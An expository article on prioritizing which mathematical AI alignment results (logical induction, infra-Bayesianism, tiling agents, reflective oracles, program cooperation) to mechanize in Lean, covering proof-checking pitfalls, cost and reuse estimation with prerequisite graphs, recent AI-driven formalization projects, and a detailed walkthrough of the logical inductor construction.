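# Choosing which alignment theorems to formalize first

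## What it takes to have a computer check a theorem

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In its mathematical branch, researchers define an idealized reasoner or agent and prove theorems about what it can predict, learn or trust. Much of this mathematics exists only in preprints and forum posts, and only human readers have checked its proofs. A proof assistant is a program that can check every step of a proof, provided the definitions, theorem and proof are written in a sufficiently exact form. Writing a theory in this form takes skilled labor and computing time, so anyone who wants to do this for alignment theory has to choose where to start.

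Logicians already use "formalize" to mean expressing mathematics inside a formal theory, which they can do on paper. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) therefore uses "mechanize" for work in a proof assistant. A result counts as mechanized once a proof assistant has accepted its statement and full proof. A formal statement is a theorem written in the assistant's language, with or without a proof.

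### From typed text to checked proof

Alignment-related projects have so far mostly used Lean, though there are other proof assistants, among them Rocq, Isabelle and Agda. In Lean a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. Most people type tactics instead of writing the term by hand. Tactics are short commands such as "split this assumption in two" or "argue by induction on n", and Lean assembles the term from them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) distinguishes the Lean file, which holds what somebody typed, from the proof term, which is the derivation that the typed text describes.

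The kernel, a small part of Lean that everything else relies on, then checks that the term has the type in question. The rest of the system runs to tens of thousands of lines and may well contain bugs. The course lecture *Introduction to Lean* explains that these bugs cannot make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel is correct, because the kernel rejects any faulty term. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

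Here is a complete example, with a definition, a theorem and a proof.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines `IsEven n`, for a natural number n, as the proposition that n = 2k for some k. The theorem's opening line introduces two natural numbers, m and n, and the assumptions that both are even, labeled `hm` and `hn`. The conclusion, after the colon, is that m + n is even, and `by` begins the proof.

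Assuming that m is even means assuming that it is twice some number. The first `obtain` names that number a and labels the equation m = 2a as `ha`. The second does the same for n, with b. The last line gives a + b as the number that the conclusion requires. This leaves the equation m + n = 2(a + b), which `omega`, a built-in procedure for linear arithmetic, proves.

Writing the definitions, stating the theorem and proving it are separate jobs, and for a substantial theorem they require different skills. Whoever writes the definitions must understand the theory and settle every case the paper left vague. Stating the theorem is usually quick once the definitions are in place. The proof is often the longest part, and it is the part a machine can check without human judgment.

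People who formalize theorems build on existing libraries. Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics for Lean, held about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026 by the count in *Introduction to Lean*, and people usually prove something by finding the right lemma there and citing it. But its coverage is uneven. A prerequisite is a definition or theorem that must be in a library before work on a target can go ahead, and adding a missing one can take more work than the target itself. For example, Mathlib lacks Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool of game theory, so Lean's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* page lists it as an open problem for formalizers. Smaller libraries build on Mathlib and cover special subjects. The one that matters most for alignment theory is *Foundation*, a Lean library for mathematical logic.

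### Gaps and added axioms

Lean users can write the word `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally, with a warning, and other proofs can cite it. This is convenient in a large project because one person can state all the lemmas and others can prove them later. But `sorry` relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to the Lean manual. A theorem may therefore look finished while a lemma it depends on, perhaps in another file, still lacks a proof.

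The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For a finished proof, the list contains at most three standard axioms. `propext` makes logically equivalent propositions equal, `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, and `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof is incomplete.

Any other entry is an axiom that somebody added. Adding one is easy, and Lean's *Axioms* page recommends it for exploring an idea before investing the time to prove it. But if an added axiom is false, or two of them conflict, every proof that depends on them is worthless. It is safer to put the assumption into the theorem itself as an explicit hypothesis. *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (2026), a statistics paper with a Lean version, assumes five published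 results in this way, including the law of the iterated logarithm. The Lean code states these results formally but does not prove them, so the theorems that use them are explicitly conditional on them. If one of the five turned out to be false as stated, the theorems that assume it would be vacuous, but the rest of the library would be unaffected. Several alignment theories rest on mathematics that no library yet contains, and this approach allows work on formalizing them to start before that mathematics has been formalized.

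### What a checked proof establishes

When the kernel accepts a proof and the list of axioms is clean, the conclusion follows from the definitions and hypotheses as written. The kernel does not check that a definition matches its name. If somebody had typed 3 instead of 2 in the definition of `IsEven` above, the same proof would still pass unchanged, but `even_add_even` would be a theorem about multiples of three. A project's trusted base consists of the definitions and statements that a person must read to know what a checked proof has established. Only careful reading protects against errors there.

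Serious projects set aside time for this reading. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), AI systems translated a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean (such translation by AI is called autoformalization). The team then checked the main theorem and every definition it depends on by hand with one of the mathematicians behind the original result, looking for weakened conclusions and extra hypotheses. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines the failure they were guarding against, in which an AI tool delivers a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind.

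A proof assistant also cannot check whether a theory describes real AI systems. For example, one line of alignment theory studies programs that read each other's source code and search for proofs about each other's behavior. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that agents in most practical settings have only partial access to one another. They may be able to query a deployed model, for instance, without seeing its weights. Even if the theorems are correct, it takes modeling and experiment to find out whether they still apply in such cases.

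The kernel can also be wrong, though rarely. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on July 25, 2026 that contained no `sorry`. It exploited a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of type definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The developers wrote in the release notes for Lean (2026) that nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug, although Kumar had shown that a similar attack could exploit a separate flaw in nanoda.

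The episode matters for alignment theory because AI will write much of the Lean code. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones. For both, it recommends a tool called comparator, which matches the theorem against a trusted copy of the statement and can check the proof with several independent kernels. The July bug worked even against comparator, but it lasted only three days after Kumar's repository appeared. A wrong definition is the larger danger for a theory whose definitions are new and contested, because it produces no error and can stay in a library for years.

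### The theories and their present state

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published it in 2016. Their main theorem proves that there is a computable process, called a logical inductor, that sets prices on logical sentences each day so that, in Levine's summary, no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk makes unbounded profit.

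Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism as forum posts in 2020. It deals with learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry calls the nonrealizable setting. It replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with an infradistribution, which generalizes a credal set (a closed convex set of distributions). Its theorems describe how to update and combine infradistributions and what an agent can guarantee in the worst case.

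Tiling agents, from a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, are agents that can approve successors that reason as they do. Some of the theorems about them describe obstacles, and others describe ways around those obstacles. The main obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, by which a theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) connects this obstacle with the problem of trusting a more capable successor.

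Reflective oracles let programs predict one another even when each may be predicting the others. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that such an oracle exists. It answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that can themselves call the oracle, and it randomizes where any definite answer would contradict itself.

As of early December 2026, no Lean version of logical induction, infra-Bayesianism or reflective oracles appears to be public. Most of the results that have been mechanized concern cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will, and a Lean project by Berns now covers these programs. Duclaux and colleagues have mechanized a version in which the programs search only for proofs of limited length, and *Proving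 Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at ICML in 2026, covers nine such programs. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* covers agents that cannot read each other's code but can make binding commitments. On a different topic, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the correctness of a protocol in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. More groundwork exists for tiling agents than for the other three theories, since *Foundation* already contains Löb's theorem and much of provability logic, the modal logic whose box operator means "it is provable that".

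### Why people want to mechanize this work

One reason to have a computer check a theorem is that its proof may contain errors. The forum post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* includes a correction to the proof of the paper's Theorem 45, which wrongly gave a machine access to the oracle. The slip is small, but an author using a proof assistant must declare such access at every step. Duclaux and colleagues refuted an example in an earlier paper on program cooperation, and formalizing *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* led to improvements in three parts of that paper. These scattered cases make it plausible that long alignment proofs contain mistakes, but they don't show how many or how serious.

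Exact definitions may be worth more. Earlier work on bounded program cooperation did not specify a proof system, requiring only that it extend ordinary arithmetic and satisfy a list of efficiency assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues specified a concrete system, including how to count the symbols in a proof. But a proof assistant cannot supply a workable definition for an idea that lacks one. The forum post *infra-Bayesian logic* reports an attempt to repair a proposal by Kosoy in which certain maps were not continuous. It considered several settings and found none that worked. Lean might have exposed the missing continuity sooner, but somebody would still have had to invent the replacement.

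The newest argument is that an AI prover can work on a formal statement without supervision, because the kernel checks whether each attempt is correct. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that these checks could also help train future provers. Language models wrote most of the Lean code in their own project. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) extends the argument to machine-learning theory in general, proposing that suitable results, especially self-contained ones about simple models, should increasingly come with a Lean proof. The paper has Lean proofs for two of its own theorems, which the team chose because they were important and because everything they depend on could be built from existing Mathlib material.

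## How to compare targets by cost, reuse and relevance

The theories above contain many more theorems than a small team could formalize at once. A sensible order depends on how much effort each target would take, how much later work could reuse the resulting mathematics, and whether work on any open problem requires it. A team can estimate all three before writing any Lean code, though effort is the easiest to estimate and relevance to open problems is the hardest.

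### Estimating the three measures

The cost of a target is the human time and computing needed to formalize it and maintain the proof, given what libraries already contain. This cost falls whenever somebody adds one of the theorem's prerequisites to Mathlib.

An estimate starts with a list of every concept and outside result that the source proof uses. Somebody searches Mathlib and *Foundation* for each item and estimates the work needed to fill the gaps. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, is a single statement. But its formalization took 11 years because the team had to build a web of definitions and supporting lemmas, as Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*. The Liquid Tensor Experiment team had to formalize large parts of condensed mathematics, a young field, before they could state their target.

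The length of the source proof matters too, but its precision may matter more. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* describes how a student with little proof assistant experience used Claude to mechanize eight rounding theorems from the student's own paper. Claude finished several of them in under an hour, but the whole job took nearly two workdays and over 5,000 lines of Lean. Most of that time was spent on faults in the paper's definitions, such as a rounding rule that left some corner cases open. Refereed mathematics has similar faults. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record in the classification of finite simple groups, besides many typographical errors and dropped hypotheses. A specialist can roughly estimate how much repair a source will need by reading a few pages closely and marking each unstated case.

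An estimate should count new definitions separately, because each one involves a choice and adds to the trusted base. Definitions can easily take up more code than the proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (Galois, 2025) reports that they made up more than 60% of the code in a half-finished formalization of a paper on concurrent programs.

Upkeep is the part of the work that people most often forget to estimate. Lean and Mathlib change constantly, so a proof that compiles today may not compile next year. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how maintainers handle breaking changes, technical debt and a growing queue of contributions to review. Code that passes review and enters Mathlib benefits from this work. Code in a separate repository depends on its owners, so an estimate should include who will repair it and for how long.

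Reuse is the number of later theorems, outside the project's own list, that need the prerequisites the project would add. A natural estimate is the number of theorems people already want to formalize that lack the same prerequisites. Counting citations inside an existing library is less useful. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lean automatically inserted 74.2% of the 8.4 million dependencies among 308,129 declarations. The second most cited declaration was `Eq.refl`, the fact that everything equals itself, while the Chinese remainder theorem was not in the top 100. The count should therefore use the kind of plan a mathematician would draw, which includes only substantial steps.

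Where the new material goes also matters, because a prerequisite probably has a smaller audience in a project's own repository than in Mathlib. *TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 25 Lean libraries, and most of the dependencies of the smaller research libraries point into Mathlib. This doesn't prove that moving a lemma there would make people use it, since Mathlib is also far larger and older than the other libraries.

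A target is relevant to a named open problem if the problem's statement uses the target's definitions or a known approach to the problem uses the target's theorem. The problem must have a name and a written statement, since otherwise almost anything could count as helping with alignment. Applying the test means writing out the problem and underlining the terms that need definitions. For example, any question about which successors an agent can approve based on proofs needs a definition of provability. If the problem needs only a target's definitions, formalizing those may be enough for now. The proof system that Duclaux and colleagues specified is highly relevant, since it let them settle a question about program cooperation that earlier work had left open.

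### Prerequisites as a graph

Targets share prerequisites, so a team can't judge them one by one. A graph makes the sharing visible. It has a node for every target and every missing prerequisite, and an arrow from each node to whatever that node directly needs. Each node v has its own cost c(v), which is the work that remains once everything it needs is in place. To finish a set S of targets, a team must finish every node that it can reach from S along the arrows. If cl(S) stands for all of these nodes, including S itself, the total cost is

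C(S) = the sum of c(v) over all v in cl(S).

Each node counts once, even if several targets need it, so the cost of two targets together is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the nodes they share.

Suppose formalizing target A takes 10 units of work and target B takes 9, and each total includes 6 units for a shared prerequisite P. That leaves 4 units specific to A and 3 specific to B, so formalizing both takes 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 units, not 19. The fixed-point theorems behind reflective oracles are a real example of a shared prerequisite.

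Now suppose a target C costs 5 and shares nothing with the others, and that A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 6.

| Targets | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1.20 |
| A and B | 13 | 19 | 1.46 |

If a team ranks single targets by value per unit of cost, C comes first. With a budget of 13, choosing C leaves 8 units, too few for either A or B, so the team gets a value of 6 when it could have had 19. Updating the costs after each choice doesn't help, because the error happens at the first choice, when the costs of A and B each include the full cost of P.

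The order can be wrong even if the team has the 18 units that all three targets require. Suppose the units are weeks, and the team wants valuable results early. The team can score an order by multiplying each target's value by the week it finishes that target and adding the results. A lower total is better. The order C, B, A scores 6 × 5 + 9 × 14 + 10 × 18 = 336. The order B, A, C scores 9 × 9 + 10 × 13 + 6 × 18 = 319, the lowest of the six possible orders. The team can avoid choosing a worse order by comparing groups of targets that share prerequisites as well as single targets.

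If there is no budget limit and the only question is which targets are worth doing at all, an exact answer is easy to compute, provided that values are additive and in the same units as costs. Each node gets a weight equal to its value minus its own cost. In the example, A and B have weight 6 each, C has weight 1, and P, which has no value of its own, has weight −6. A set of nodes is closed if it contains everything its members need. The best plan is the closed set with the largest total weight, which textbooks call a maximum-weight closure.

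A standard method finds the closed set with the greatest total weight by turning the graph into a network of pipes. A source feeds each node of positive weight through a pipe whose capacity is that weight. Each node of negative weight drains into a sink through a pipe whose capacity is the size of its weight, and pipes of unlimited capacity run from every node to its prerequisites. A cut divides the network into a source side and a sink side, and its capacity is the total capacity of the pipes crossing from the first to the second. If a node were on the source side and its prerequisite on the sink side, an unlimited pipe would cross the cut, so the nodes on the source side of any finite cut form a closed set. The capacity of such a cut is the positive weight left out plus the size of the negative weight taken in, which equals the total positive weight minus the weight of the chosen set. The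 smallest cut therefore gives the best set, and fast algorithms for finding it have existed for decades.

In the example, the smallest cut has capacity 6 and severs the pipe from P to the sink. The total positive weight is 13, so the best plan, which includes all three targets, has weight 13 − 6 = 7. A and B each show no gain when judged separately, because the cost of each equals its value, but together they gain 6.

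A budget makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Even without shared prerequisites, it is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. With sharing, it is hard even when all the costs are equal. For example, suppose each person in a network is a prerequisite costing 1, and each pair of acquaintances is a target that requires both people and costs nothing more. With a budget of k, a team can complete k(k − 1)/2 targets only if the network contains k people who all know each other, and finding such groups is NP-hard. This hardly matters in practice for alignment theory, because twenty targets have only about a million subsets and a laptop can check them all. Getting trustworthy costs and values is harder.

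A second proof of the same theorem is usually worth less than the first, so we can't always add values as this model requires. A target may also have several possible proofs with different prerequisites, but every arrow in the graph marks a compulsory prerequisite. A team with a choice of proofs therefore has to draw a separate graph for each.

Proofs of the same theorem can be very different to formalize, as de Finetti's theorem in probability shows. The theorem states that an infinite sequence of observations whose order carries no information behaves like independent draws from some unknown distribution. In *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*, Freer (2026) mechanized three proofs, each of which required filling a different gap in Mathlib. According to the file listing in Reservoir's *Exchangeability*, the proof with the lightest dependencies took 24 files, the most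 of the three. The proof based on martingales, a standard tool for studying random processes, took 12.

The definition of reuse above leaves out theorems on the project's own list to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If A and B are both on the list, the graph already counts the cost of their shared prerequisite only once. Adding points for reuse because A helps B would count that saving again.

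### What recent projects have cost

Before AI did much of the work, large formalizations took years. The Odd Order theorem, which concerns finite groups with an odd number of elements, took six. That theorem is one ingredient of the classification of finite simple groups. In 2026, Axiom's engineers and mathematicians formalized the full classification in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents. A five-year grant had funded a human-led formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that Claude had formalized it in 11 days. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run in which a team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in little more than a day.

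| Project | Time | Who did the work | Lines of code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Color theorem (from 2000) | 5 years | People | | Min and colleagues |
| Kepler conjecture (from 2003) | 11 years | People | | Min and colleagues |
| Odd Order theorem (from 2006) | 6 years | People | | Min and colleagues |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment (from 2020) | 1.5 years | People | | Min and colleagues |
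| De Finetti's theorem, three proofs (January 2026) | Just under 3 months | One person making heavy use of Claude and GPT models | 43,500 | Freer |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | 11 days | One researcher and dozens of agents | 13 million | Anthropic |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run (November 2026) | 28.7 hours | 1,000 agents, given definitions and 47 proved lemmas | About 1.9 million | Martin |
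| Finite simple groups (October 2026) | 24 days | Axiom's staff and dozens of agents | 43.1 million | Axiom |

These times measure how long each project ran, not how much labor it took. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. If all 31 had worked for the full 24 days, the total would be 744 person-days, or about two years of one person working every day. The first Fermat run needed much less human direction, mostly occasional instructions about which part to do next, but it generated about six billion output tokens.

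AI accounts for only part of the saving. People took a year and a half to formalize the prime number theorem in the 2000s, and Min and colleagues contrast this with the three weeks an AI-assisted team needed for a sharper version. But they also note that the later team built mostly on Mathlib, which by then contained the necessary analysis and number theory. Alignment theories can also use Mathlib's foundations for probability and logic, but nobody has built their more specialized prerequisites yet.

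For a team without a large computing budget, the de Finetti project is probably the closest comparison, because one person filled gaps in Mathlib's probability theory to reach a specific theorem. Today's models would presumably make it faster. Anthropic also mentions a small experiment in which agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. All of these projects worked from proofs that specialists had studied for years, so a forum post that few people have read closely may need far more repair per page.

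### Which costs AI has reduced

AI saves the most on finding proofs. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tools made seven people more accurate at formalizing short proofs but made no significant difference to their speed. The study took place before coding agents became common. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), an automated system produced 1,506 proofs of small missing lemmas for about $0.33 each, or $0.46 including the cost of finding and stating the lemmas. These figures exclude the time people spent selecting lemmas and reviewing them for Mathlib.

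Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, measured how large that omission can be. They wrote the statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, and gave Claude a textbook proof to follow. Claude completed a proof of about 5,000 lines in nine active days. One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing it as library code, and Claude needed about two more weeks to respond. The expert judged that only one of the 62 definitions Claude had written was done properly. Many were too narrow. For instance, Claude had defined one construction only for sheaves of abelian groups, although it makes sense much more generally and later users may well need the general version.

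After the review, the agents made the specific changes requested, including some that required extensive rewriting, but the definitions as a whole did not get noticeably better. This was a single theorem in the spring of 2026, and models have improved since. Still, the pattern makes sense, because Lean reports an error when a proof fails but not when a definition is too narrow.

A wrong definition can also waste proving time. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a textbook definition so long that an agent missed a condition at the end. Later attempts to prove a theorem about it kept failing, and the agents could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can find such an error by tracing which definitions the failing cases depend on. A new theory may have no textbook to compare against, so the expert would have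 to know the theory well.

Review is still largely a human job. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers formalized by AI, warns that people must still verify whether its formal statements match the originals. Most repairs after a library change are local and guided by clear error messages, and Ilin and Nugent found agents good at this kind of work. Maintenance may therefore be getting easier, but there is now much more code to maintain.

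Seven mathematicians with long experience of Lean doubt that much of this code is worth keeping. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that a formalization has little value if nobody uses it, and they expect little lasting use of the 13 million lines on Fermat. They describe a project on sphere packing whose members tried to clean up a proof that a company's AI had written, and then found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with help from AI. Axiom has since tried to meet this objection. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released in November 2026, covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in some 16 million lines, organized as a library for other projects to import. The test will be whether they do. For alignment theory, the lesson is to count reuse only where somebody has budgeted for good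 definitions. (Cheaper proofs may also shift the balance toward general libraries.)

Lines of code are now a poor measure of how hard a theorem was to formalize. The second Fermat proof was one-seventh the length of the first. Its agents started with definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run, but they also had a newer model and a different way of working together, and nobody has separated these effects. Dividing lines by pages of the source doesn't work well either. The classification of finite simple groups comes to roughly 2,900 lines per page of the original proof, and the Stacks Project to about 2,100. The first Fermat proof comes to about 100,000 lines for each of the 129 pages in Andrew Wiles's paper, largely because Wiles could cite a lot of earlier mathematics that Mathlib did not contain. Page counts are useful for estimating effort only if they include the cited work still missing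 from Mathlib. Line counts are still worth recording because every line takes time to compile and may need repair. Hours of human work, computing used and the number of new definitions are better for comparing effort.

### When researchers disagree about relevance

Scoring relevance means assuming that the open problem and its theory will still matter when the work is done. Researchers disagree about which alignment theories will last. One fair objection is that a single relevance score hides this disagreement and lets whoever sets the weights decide which target ranks first.

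The objection is right about single numbers, but a team can instead check how far the weights can move before its decision changes. If one target does at least as well as another on cost, reuse and relevance, it ranks at least as high whatever the weights.

Other comparisons hold over a limited range of probabilities, which can be calculated for the example above. Suppose A and B belong to different theories, and each keeps its value only if its theory lasts, with probability p for A's theory and q for B's. C keeps its value of 6 in any case. With a budget of 13, doing both A and B has an expected value of 10p + 9q, which beats C when it exceeds 6. People who think the two theories are equally likely to last should choose A and B if that probability is above about 32%. Someone who gives B's theory no chance of lasting should still prefer A to C if p is above 60%.

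All these people would also start with P, since both A and B depend on it, and they can put off their disagreement until P is finished. If both theories fail, P's only remaining value is its use in other mathematics, so a shared prerequisite is a safer start when it would belong in a general library anyway.

Once P is in place, A costs 4 more and B costs 3 more. A should then come first only if p is more than 1.2 times q. Two researchers who differ slightly about the theories' prospects could reasonably order A and B differently, and a more careful scoring system would not resolve their disagreement.

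## Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Let φ be the sentence that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability never make a statement less probable than something that implies it. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a reasoner who obeys those laws must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating any digits of π. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replace these laws with a weaker requirement, which treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and limits what traders can gain from them.

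### The logical induction criterion

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives a rational price between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The price of a sentence φ is the price of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

Proofs arrive through a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. For example, Dₙ could be the theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters.

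A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". These rules treat each quantified sentence as a single unit, so a world can stay plausible for a long time even though the axioms rule it out.

A trading strategy for day n lists finitely many sentences. For each sentence, it gives the number of shares to buy as a continuous function of all prices up to and including day n. A negative number means selling. Buying x shares of φ at price p is worth x(1 − p) in worlds where φ is true and −xp in worlds where φ is false. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. A trader is efficiently computable if some program outputs the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

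A trader's net worth in a given world is the total value of all its trades so far in that world. The trader exploits the market if the set of its net worths, across every day n and every world plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices φ at $0.40 and not-φ at $0.45 every day, and a trader buys one share of each daily for $0.85. Every plausible world makes exactly one of the two sentences true, so each pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.15 a day. After n days its net worth is $0.15n in every plausible world. This is never negative and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market, even if the axioms can neither prove nor refute φ and neither share ever pays out.

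A more flexible trader reacts to changing prices. Let s be the sum of the two prices on a given day, and let the trader buy 1 − s shares of each sentence, selling when s is above 1. A pair of shares is worth 1 − s more than it costs, so the day's gain is (1 − s)². At the prices above, this is only $0.0225 a day, but the trader profits whether s is above or below 1 and never loses. It exploits the market unless the daily gains add up to a finite total. In a logical inductor, the sum of the prices of φ and not-φ must therefore approach $1, though the criterion allows any finite number of days when the sum is far from $1.

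### Constructing a logical inductor

The proof of the main theorem uses three subroutines to build a computable logical inductor for any deductive process. The market maker takes a single trader's strategy as input and sets prices against it, the budgeter limits a trader's losses, and the trading firm merges all efficiently computable traders into one.

Suppose the day's strategy involves k sentences. The earlier prices are already known, so the number of shares it buys of sentence i is a continuous function Tᵢ(v) of the day's prices v = (v₁, ..., vₖ). The market maker relies on a price-adjustment map, which replaces each price vᵢ with

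max(0, min(1, vᵢ + Tᵢ(v))).

The map raises each price by the number of shares the strategy would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to a price is odd, but the map is continuous and sends the cube of possible price vectors into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one vector unchanged.

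At such a fixed point, the strategy buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0. If it bought a sentence for less than $1, the map would raise the price, and if it sold one for more than $0, the map would lower the price, so the vector would not be a fixed point. Each sentence is worth between $0 and $1 in every world, so the day's trade cannot make a profit in any of them.

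If a trader buys 1 − s shares each of φ and not-φ, where s is the sum of their prices, the fixed points are exactly the pairs of prices that add up to $1. The market maker therefore sets coherent prices even though it has no rule about negation.

The proof also shows why strategies must be continuous. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50. A discontinuous trader could buy one share of χ when its price is below $0.50 and sell one otherwise. The map would then send every price below $0.50 to $1 and every other price to $0, so it would have no fixed point.

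The market maker does not need to find an exact fixed point, which may have irrational coordinates. The value of the trade on day n depends only on which of the k sentences are true, so there are at most 2ᵏ cases. The trader's largest gain across these cases varies continuously with the prices. It is at most zero at a fixed point, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ at some nearby vector of rational prices. The market maker tries rational vectors one by one until it finds one where the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in every case. Brouwer's theorem is needed only to prove that this search ends. Gains of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than $1, so the trader never exploits the market.

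But the criterion covers infinitely many traders, and if they all shared one account, some traders' losses could cancel another's profits. The budgeter limits those losses. Given a budget of b dollars, it calculates how much money the trader has left in each plausible world and scales down the day's trade so that the trader cannot overspend in any of them. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 has a net worth of −$3 in some plausible world. It has $2 left in that world, so the budgeter halves a trade that could lose $4 there. If the trader's original trades would have used up the budget on an earlier day, the budgeter cancels all its later trades. It doesn't change the trades of a trader whose losses always stay below b.

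The trading firm lists all efficiently computable traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program has not output a valid strategy by then, that trader does nothing. Trader k joins the firm on day k, in separate copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the copy with budget b gets weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Only finitely many traders are active on any day, and all copies of a trader with large enough budgets trade identically, so the firm can calculate its total trade exactly.

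Suppose that trader k exploits the market. Its losses stay below some whole number of dollars b, so its copy with budget b exploits the market too, and the firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profits. All the other copies together can cost the firm at most $2, the sum of every budget times its weight, so the firm would also exploit the market. But the market maker sets each day's prices to counter the firm's trade, so the firm never gains as much as $1. This contradiction proves that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

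### What a Lean version needs

This construction needs only simple logic. Its sentences can be Boolean combinations of any countable set of atoms, because the proof never uses the internal structure of quantified sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the atoms could be bits in a webcam image. In Lean, a world could then be defined as an assignment of truth values to the atoms alone, so it would automatically obey the rules for the connectives.

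A formalization can represent trading strategies as arbitrary continuous functions if it aims only to prove that suitable prices exist. The algorithm, however, needs strategies that a program can write down and evaluate exactly. The paper builds these from prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values and the function 1/max(1, x). A Lean version needs a type for such expressions, a function that evaluates them and a proof that they are all continuous. Finding rational prices near a fixed point then takes only basic facts about continuous functions. The fixed-point theorem is much deeper, but a project can assume it as an explicit hypothesis if no library has it yet.

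Polynomial time looks like a larger gap. Mathlib defines polynomial-time computation by a Turing machine, but its page on the subject includes a proof only for the identity function. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a library that aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics, and describes the computer science already available in Lean as quite limited.

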